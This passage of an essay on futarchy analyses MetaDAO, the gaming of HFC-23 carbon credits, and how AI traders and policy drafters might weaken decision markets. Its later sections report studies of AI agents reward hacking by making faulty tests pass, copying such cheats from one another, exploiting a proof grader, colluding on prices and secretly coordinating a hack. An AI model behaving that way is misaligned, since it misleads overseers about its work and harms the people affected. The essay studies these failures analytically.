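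The total Galaxy counted is modest, but MetaDAO has been growing. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six new token sales on the platform in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each of the previous quarters.

These markets have made some decisions that insiders might have avoided. Bankless reports that MetaDAO's market approved a plan to destroy some of its tokens against the team's wishes. Another market decided to close mtnCapital, a spin-off that had lost momentum, and refund its token holders. That closure counts in the markets' favor, because people who run a fund rarely volunteer to shut it down.

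At least one trader has tried to get a proposal approved by manipulating a decision market. Ben Hawkins proposed that MetaDAO sell him $50,000 worth of its tokens below the market price. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, which relies on MetaDAO's co-founder, Hawkins put $250,000 into pushing up the token's price in the market conditional on approval. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. This fits the theory that manipulators attract better-informed opponents. But if the trades conditional on approval were reversed when the proposal failed, as is usual, Hawkins got his money back, so the attempt may have cost him very little.

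MetaDAO doesn't rely on its markets alone. According to a company filing summarized by Blockworks, any three of six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal, although the filing also describes the markets as making all the decisions. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* reports that two larger projects, Jito and Drift, have set up decision markets on MetaDAO but also have pages on a platform for ordinary token voting. We therefore can't tell how these organizations would have fared without any human override.

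Voting may be an easy standard to meet. *Futarchy in decentralized science* estimates that about 1.3% of token holders took part in one vote at AthenaDAO, which funds scientific research, casting six votes in all. In the paper's simulation, futarchy agreed with every past decision examined at VitaDAO, another research funder. However, the simulation involved no trading. The researchers estimated how each proposal would turn out if it passed or failed, and they already knew the results of the votes.

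We can learn little about a national futarchy from these organizations, mainly because their metric, the token price, leaves out so little. Most people who buy a token want its price to go up. If they dislike a decision, they can sell and leave, which is much easier than leaving a country. The price omits nothing comparable to time with one's own children, or at least nothing that holders care about as holders.

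### Paying factories to destroy a gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the accounting rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave factories in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries could buy a credit and emit one more tonne.

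A factory could earn carbon credits by burning its HFC-23 instead of releasing it, which was useful, but it could also earn them by making extra HFC-23 to burn. In Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider describes the temptation: "you get thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed."

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. If it runs carefully, its waste ratio is 1.1%, so it produces 110 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns about 1.3 million credits for destroying it. If it lets the ratio rise to 3%, it produces 300 tonnes and earns about 3.5 million credits. At €10 a credit, the additional 190 tonnes bring in about €22 million. Destroying them costs less than €0.4 million, at the €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent given in *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010), a report by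 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The buyers of the extra credits can then emit 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with no real reduction at the factory to offset them.

The CDM had most of the features that Kaufman's commenters found reassuring in a futarchy, although it wasn't a decision market, because nobody traded forecasts to choose policies. It worked at human speed, through separate companies and auditors, none of which set out to harm the climate. The factories' monitoring reports were public. A board could change the formula, and governments could refuse the credits.

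#### Who noticed, and when

The CDM's board approved the formula on September 26, 2003, according to a memo by Schwank (2004) that lists concerns about it. A year later, Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, told the board they were very worried about the formula's consequences for the climate and the ozone layer. The first HFC-23 credits were issued in February 2006, 16 months after this warning, so experts had seen the danger before anyone could profit from it.

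The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* describes two caps that the board then added. A factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-production year between 2000 and 2004. Its waste ratio counted only up to its lowest yearly level in that period, and never above 3%. These caps prevented unlimited gaming, but a factory that reduced its waste below the cap would lose money. Fourteen of the 19 factories had their highest production in the last year of the base period, after the program had become public. They may have been inflating their caps, although demand for HCFC-22 was also growing.

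The Swiss group Noe21 asked the board to fix the incentives in December 2007. CDM Watch, a campaign group that monitored the program, complained in *Trouble with HFC-23 Projects* (May 2009) that the board had still not considered the request. It submitted its own request in April 2010, with evidence from the factories' reports. According to EIA, 13 projects kept their waste ratios at or just above the level that earned the most credits. One factory in Changshu, China, had reached its yearly production cap and could earn no credits from December 2008 to April 2009. In those months its waste ratio averaged 1.1%, far below its usual level, while it made about as much HCFC-22 as before. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a later academic study, also finds that factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits.

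The World Bank defended the program. It had agreed in 2006 to buy almost 130 million credits, worth €775 million, from two Chinese factories. In Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, the bank calls CDM Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic" and the evidence insufficient. In November 2010, the board's expert panel confirmed the allegations for particular factories but found that others behaved differently. The panel said it couldn't determine exactly where the formula gave too many credits, but it recommended changing the formula.

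The board followed this advice and suspended the formula for new projects while it revised it. But according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights* (2010), at the same meeting the board released the credits of 12 projects whose claims had been under review. CDM Watch's *UN Issues Millions of Carbon Credits* (2010) pointed out that a new formula would apply to existing projects only after their current crediting periods, which could last seven or ten years.

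At a meeting in November 2011, the board adopted a new formula that cut the credits by two-thirds, according to EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). At the same meeting, it renewed a South Korean project under the old formula and backdated the renewal to January 2010, which was worth up to 4.3 million credits.

The European Commission separately barred HFC-23 credits from the European carbon market from January 2013, through *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*, adopted on June 7, 2011. Companies could still use credits for earlier reductions to cover their 2012 emissions until April 30, 2013. The Commission objected that the credits encouraged factories to keep making HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer. European governments were meanwhile paying developing countries to stop making it. The credit formula counted only the HFC-23 that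 factories destroyed, so it did not measure damage to the ozone layer.

| Part of the correction | Time |
|---|---|
| From approval of the formula to the experts' warnings, September 2003 to October 2004 | 1 year |
| From Noe21's request to the new formula, December 2007 to November 2011 | 3 years 11 months |
| From CDM Watch's request to the last use of the credits in Europe, April 2010 to April 2013 | 3 years |
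| From approval to the last use in Europe | 9 years 7 months |

Even this was not the end everywhere. One Chinese factory's crediting period under the old rules ran until April 2016.

People took about a year to notice the problem and more than eight years to finish acting on it. Publicity worked quite well because outsiders could build their case from the factories' own reports. But the evidence didn't stop the payments. EIA's figures imply that HFC-23 projects had received about 220 million credits by August 2010. The total had reached 540 million by July 2015. About 60% of the credits came after CDM Watch submitted its evidence, although many of them represented gas that a factory would otherwise have released.

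#### Russia without the caps

Two Russian chemical plants show how much the caps mattered. They took part in Joint Implementation, a similar program for industrialized countries, and also earned credits for destroying SF6, an even more potent gas. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that the plants' two original projects initially followed the CDM's caps. In June 2011, the month the European Union adopted its ban, the projects switched to a formula without caps and backdated the change to January 2010.

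Production of both waste gases jumped at about that time to levels the plants had never reached before, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from making more waste per tonne of product. Kollmuss and colleagues cite an estimate by Schneider and Kollmuss that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of all the credits they earned without the caps.

Bureau Veritas, an outside auditor for the plants, accepted the new documents, which stated that the plants had destroyed no HFC-23 before the program began. The original documents, which another auditor had confirmed, stated that they had. Bureau Veritas also didn't question the plants' reports of destroying more HFC-23 in some periods than they had produced.

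Joint Implementation had a further safeguard. The host country had to give up one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued. A country that handed out credits too freely would have to cut its emissions elsewhere. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, so it could give some up without cutting emissions.

#### What nobody recovered

In the damage formula, F is the harm that remains after the correction. Each excess Russian credit let someone emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, so F here is up to about 30 million tonnes. Neither Europe's ban nor the CDM's new formula undid the emissions that companies had already covered with bad credits. The factories' owners also kept years of profits from the program.

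It is less clear whether the CDM's HFC-23 projects did harm overall. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that the caps often left factories without credit for gas they destroyed. It compares the credits that 12 factories received with what those factories would probably have emitted without the program. In the middle scenario, about 14% of the credits didn't correspond to any real reduction, but the factories destroyed almost exactly that much gas without credit, so the two errors cancelled. Across all scenarios, the result ranges from 147 million tonnes of extra emissions to 555 million tonnes fewer.

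This is a serious reply to campaigners who called most of the credits fake. But it depends on how much gas the factories would have made without the program, which nobody can observe. It also doesn't make the gaming harmless. Munnings and colleagues calculate that, in the same middle scenario, emissions would have been about 76 million tonnes lower if factories hadn't inflated their baselines.

About 14% of credits were unearned in the program with caps and at least 66% in the one without them, although the two estimates use different methods. The caps made the failure less severe because they limited how far anyone could push the number, even while the correction was slow.

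Ending the payments was risky too. EIA reported in 2011 that China had threatened to release all of its HFC-23 unless Europe dropped its ban. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that factories that left the program and stopped burning the gas could emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The Commission replied that past profits should be enough to pay for the burning. China's threat resembles that of the DAO's supplier, who would withdraw its services if the grant failed, except that here the program had paid for the equipment that made it dependent on the factories' cooperation.

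### Does every system have a number?

Hanson could say that none of this is peculiar to markets. He tells critics on Overcoming Bias that every political system has some measure that determines who wins. In a democracy the measure is votes, and people try to game those too, so having a measure can't be an objection to futarchy in particular. He adds that a proposal doesn't have to solve every problem as long as it doesn't make any of them worse.

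He is right that no system escapes Goodhart's law altogether, but votes can reflect values that a defined metric omits. A mother who is unhappy with the childcare credit can vote against the government even if no statistician has defined a measure of time with one's own child. The metric W can reflect her unhappiness only if representatives have already found a way to include it. Her vote is still a very crude signal, because one choice every few years has to cover thousands of decisions and she may blame the wrong policy. W is better at tracing harm to its cause.

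Systems also differ in how tightly the measure controls each decision. A legislator who wants to be reelected still decides many things that won't win or lose her a vote. She can follow her conscience, her party or an adviser who knows the subject on these. Under futarchy, every proposal that reaches the markets is accepted or rejected based on its predicted effect on W.

In *Issues with Futarchy*, Lizka Vaintrob uses a thought experiment to test the idea that an explicit measure is better than none. American colleges care only about their place in one official ranking, and a committee has chosen sensible criteria for it, such as selectivity, the number of teachers per student, campus gyms and alumni donations. Colleges would pay people to apply so that they could reject more applicants. They would hire people at random to teach one small class each, build terrible gyms and hold enormous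 parties for donors.

The committee could switch to criteria that are harder to fake. If it counted graduation rates, colleges might let everyone graduate. If it counted graduates' earnings, colleges might close every department except engineering and computer science. The second case is more worrying because the earnings would be real, but students who wanted to study history would have nowhere to study it.

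Real colleges care about rankings too, but a dean can refuse to build a useless gym because it would be embarrassing. Vaintrob assumes this protection away. The assumption describes futarchy's decision rule quite well, since a rule can't feel embarrassment, though it may seem unfair to futarchy as a whole, which would still have courts, officials and people who write proposals.

The evidence on human discretion is mixed. The CDM's experts found that some factories didn't follow the pattern of gaming, and that some seemed to voluntarily destroy gas for which they could earn no credits. But in Russia, all the plants' HFC-23 and SF6 operations produced more waste gas once it paid to do so. People with discretion also approved the removal of the caps, passed the implausible reports and left Noe21's request unanswered. An automatic rule that kept the caps in place would have done better than these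 people.

Discretion also blocks good policies. Suppose three people must approve a bill, and each independently stops 40% of exploits and 10% of good policies. Together, they stop about 78% of exploits and 27% of good policies. If a good policy does 1 unit of good and an exploit does 3 units of harm, this protection is worth having only if more than about 10% of proposals are exploits. If an exploit does 50 units of harm, perhaps because nobody can reverse it, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

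The case for an automatic rule is strongest where exploits are rare and easy to undo, as they may be when a DAO decides how to spend its treasury. It is much weaker for national policy, where one approved exploit can shape the country for decades. The rate of exploits also depends on how much people can earn from them, as it did when factories gamed the formula in the HFC-23 program. A futarchy that paid a tenfold refund for every successful proposal would attract people who are good at finding flaws in W.

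#### Are corporations already slow AIs?

Companies owned the HFC-23 plants, and some writers regard companies as a slow kind of AI. The science fiction writer Charles Stross made this comparison in a 2017 talk. Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, argued that year that people in Silicon Valley fear an AI that resembles their own companies, because it pursues one goal without evaluating whether it should. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018 that people who worry about superintelligent computers really are worried about computers, and that comparing AI to corporations doesn't address their concern.

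Alexander's reply is convincing about capability. A company's plans come from its employees, who can't think much faster or better than the regulators. The Changshu factory's method was simple enough for a campaign group to detect in public reports. A superintelligent AI given the same formula might have found a way to earn credits that no outsider would understand.

But Stross and Chiang have a point about goals. A climate program gave the HFC-23 plants a reason to make more waste because its formula paid for the wrong thing, and the plants had time to exploit it before anyone changed it. Speed and intelligence make such a failure worse, but a slow organization with ordinary employees can produce it too.

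However, the comparison exaggerates how single-minded companies are. According to EIA, manufacturers in Europe and the United States voluntarily destroyed their HFC-23, at a cost of about $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The last American plant to start did so only in 2009, and the companies may have cared more about their reputation than about doing right. Still, managers could decide to spend the money without a formula that rewarded them for it. In a futarchy, a proposal to do the same would pass only if W already included the climate, or if traders expected the proposal to raise something else in W.

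## Do the differences last once AI systems trade and write policy?

When Kaufman compared futarchy with AI in 2015, everyone in the discussion assumed that people would do the trading and write the proposals. Hanson's basic rule doesn't require this. Anyone who pays the fee can make a proposal, and a contract on W pays a program as much as it pays Maria.

Some of futarchy's protections would remain if AI systems traded and wrote policy. W would still be public, representatives would still have the legal power to amend it, and the decision rule itself would do nothing to prevent an amendment.

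Other protections depend on the people involved. Hanson's two-week averaging period would stay the same, but the months people spend thinking of, drafting and studying a bill could shrink to hours, and the exchange can run a thousand markets at once. Traders' judgments vary because the traders are different people. Proposals are readable partly because people write them for other people, but an AI system can produce 5,000 pages of cross-references as easily as 20 pages of plain English. Officials who find the childcare credit repugnant can delay it, but if software administers the credit, there may be no officials left to do so.

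### How much has already changed?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Luck could easily explain the summer gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring contest.

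AI also appears to match superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the dispute, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market moves if they are anchored to market prices. This objection matters for decision markets because a trader who only follows the current price adds no information to it.

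These contests mostly test forecasts of what will happen, while a futarchy needs forecasts of what would happen under each policy. About a year before Alexander (2026) described the problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a country.

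Programs already do much of the trading in ordinary prediction markets. The best figures come from *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. Bitquery counted an account as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Between September 2025 and August 2026, only 0.5% of accounts met this test, but they accounted for 63% of the trades and 28% of the money. The test misses programs that never trade in all 24 hours of a day. An earlier Bloomberg analysis, summarized in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, put bots at 5% of accounts and 75% of volume. Volume is an unreliable measure, however, because researchers at Columbia University estimated that 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years was artificial,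 according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

These figures probably overstate how much of a national futarchy would be run by machines today. On Polymarket, machines account for 55% of the money in bets with less than 15 minutes to go, but only 16% in bets with more than a week to go, and a contract on national welfare would last for years. Many of the machines are probably simple programs that react quickly to price changes and couldn't evaluate a tax bill. Bitquery found that, as a group, they lost about $470,000 to other traders before fees over nine days in August. One founder told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, but we hear less from founders whose AIs lost money. Still, the machines' share of the money nearly doubled in under a year.

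### Many traders, few opinions

A crowd forecasts well if its members make different mistakes. If each pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, then N forecasters are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large N gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model bet against each other on quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy, and adding more copies, up to 40, didn't help. Much of the similarity came from training on people's preferences between answers, which pushes a model toward one favored kind of response. The correlation between different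 companies' models was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These were small, older models, and the quiz was about common misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike.

Larger models from different companies may not be more independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 real forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, though the study could easily have missed a small effect.

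In the earlier example, 100 independent traders almost never approved a policy that had no effect on W, while a single trader approved 34% of such policies by chance. If the 100 traders' errors have a correlation of 0.2, as people's might, the group approves 19%. At a correlation of 0.77 it approves 32%, so 100 traders do little better than one.

A real market can do better than an average, since one trader with a different opinion and enough money can correct everyone else. But fewer opinions already matter than the number of traders suggests. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of Polymarket accounts accounted for 79% of participation by amount. Adding more bots can also make a forecast worse. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten.

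Proposers can also exploit errors that traders share. Suppose most traders use the same model, and a firm runs 1,000 versions of a useless bill through it before paying the fee to propose one. If the model's errors on these versions are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its estimate for the most overrated version will be about 0.16 too high. That is well above the 0.02 margin, so the bill becomes law even though it doesn't raise W. Similar versions would have similar errors, which would reduce the gain, but a firm can't run this test on human traders at all.

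Hanson's safeguard of using the median of several agencies' figures could fail for the same reason. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three AI models judged how real bets had turned out, each with an accuracy of about 82%. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was less accurate because the models often got the same questions wrong. Three statistical agencies using similar models would sometimes publish the same wrong number.

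Similar AI traders might not compete with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight AI agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The usual defense against a manipulator is that other traders are quick to profit by trading against him. Nobody has shown that AI traders would hold back from this, but the experiment makes the defense less certain.

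### Cheating that spreads

An exploit may also spread from one AI system to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

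Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Vaid then varied what agents could see of their teammates' work.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
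|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% versus 32%). This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. The share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

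The experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. Models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How they differ may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

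In a futarchy, an approved exploit would enter the public record as an accepted example. Agents drafting policy could read the childcare credit and then propose credits for paid cooking and cleaning. They might need even less encouragement than Vaid's agents, because no rule forbids proposing a tax credit. Publicity would then help exploits spread as well as help people notice them. Repeal might only partly discourage copying. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after, which is a reason to prefer blocking an exploit to repealing it.

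Google DeepMind provides an example outside this kind of controlled comparison. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that one of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems found a flaw in the program that graded their proofs. The exploit spread through a shared library, and some initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, and the exploit then helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They noticed the problem almost at once but had no way to stop it.

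### Ten times as many exploits

In the earlier model of the correction lag, two exploits a year kept about 5.4 reversible ones in force. If AI drafting raises the rate to 20 a year, while the reversible share stays at nine-tenths and the lag at three years, the number in force is

20 × 0.9 × 3 = 54.

Ten times as many exploits would do ten times the damage at any given time. Permanent exploits would also build up ten times as fast, reaching 60 after 30 years instead of 6. To get back to 5.4 reversible exploits in force, people would have to cut the lag from three years to less than four months, and permanent exploits would still build up just as fast.

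Hanson's fee probably wouldn't prevent the increase. A firm whose bills usually pass already profits from the refund, so cheaper drafting lets it submit more.

A defender could reply that AI would also write ten times as many good policies. If the proportions stay the same, each good policy comes with no more damage than before, and some voters may gladly accept that. But W would become unreliable sooner. If it were reliable for 6 units of change, as in the earlier example, and policies moved the country 10 units a year instead of 1, representatives would have to revise it about every seven months. They would need to learn what people think of the new conditions, agree on a change and pass it before most voters had lived under those conditions for a year.

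### AI since 2015

AI has changed too since Kaufman's commenters pictured a system with a permanently fixed goal. Developers in 2026 replace their systems frequently. Between October 13 and November 17, ARC Prize, which tests AI models, listed results for three versions of Google's Gemini 4 and for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each new version gives a developer a chance to correct what the last one was rewarded for. A futarchy that revised W once a year would change its goal much less often.

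AI systems now also work in large groups, so the contrast between a single optimizer and a crowd is less natural. Governments regulate the companies that make these systems, and the companies have their own safeguards, but these protections have limits. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and warns that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

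In 2015, futarchy looked slow, varied and correctable compared with an AI that was fast, single-minded and fixed. A futarchy full of AI traders would be fast and less varied, while today's AI is correctable. Some AI systems now compare well with futarchy in one respect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty tests, whereas a decision rule that compares two prices would approve any "solution" that raised the score.

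However, people who worried about AI in 2015 mostly had in mind a superintelligent system that could prevent its own retraining. Developers can still withdraw and retrain the systems of 2026, so those systems don't refute that worry. A futarchy's rule will never act to prevent an amendment to W, however clever the traders become. Voters can also amend W through their representatives, whereas a private company decides how to retrain its model.

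Similarity among AI traders could have an advantage. Maria can't stop an exploit by refusing to bet on it, because someone else will take the profit. But if three companies supply nearly all the models that trade and draft bills, and all three train their models to refuse to work on obvious exploits, far fewer people may be able to take her place. Anyone could still run a model whose weights are public, so this works only if the remaining traders have too little money to move the price. It would also give three companies a kind of veto over national policy without voters' consent.

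### AI as a reader

AI could shorten the correction lag, which is the best reason for optimism. Reading 1,000 long proposals a year would take about 18 people, so 10,000 would take about 180. Enough copies of an AI system could read all 10,000 in an afternoon. Suppose 50 of them are exploits, and the system flags 90% of the exploits and 2% of the rest. People must then review about 244 proposals, of which 45 are exploits.

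Representatives could also have AI search a new definition of W for flaws before it takes effect. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and they found 266. Such searches would also help exploiters, but defenders have an advantage because one amendment, such as counting home production, can close many gaps at once.

No single search would find everything, though. In a smaller run, Anthropic assigned separate agents to particular parts of the same software, and they found 21 flaws, nine of which the swarm had missed. An exploiter who searched W differently from the representatives could likewise find flaws they had missed.

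A reviewing system might share the blind spots of the system that drafted the bill, though Vaid's results are fairly encouraging. The AI reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But it had a written rule to apply, and an exploit of W breaks no written rule. To catch one, the reviewing system would have to recognize that parents like Ana and Ben want to be at home, while Carla and Dev would rather have jobs. Unlike a price, it could make a reasonable guess from what people have written about their lives. Someone could then check that guess by asking the parents.

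Somebody also has to act on the warning. If AI readers noticed exploits immediately, the childcare credit's lag would fall from three years to the one year that repeal takes. At 20 exploits a year, there would still be 20 × 0.9 × 1 = 18 reversible exploits in force, more than three times as many as in the slower futarchy with human readers. If representatives could instead block 90% of exploits before they passed, only two a year would become law, the original rate. Hanson's design doesn't give them that power. They would need something like the Treasury's temporary power over the Bank of England, and the will to use it about 18 times a year.
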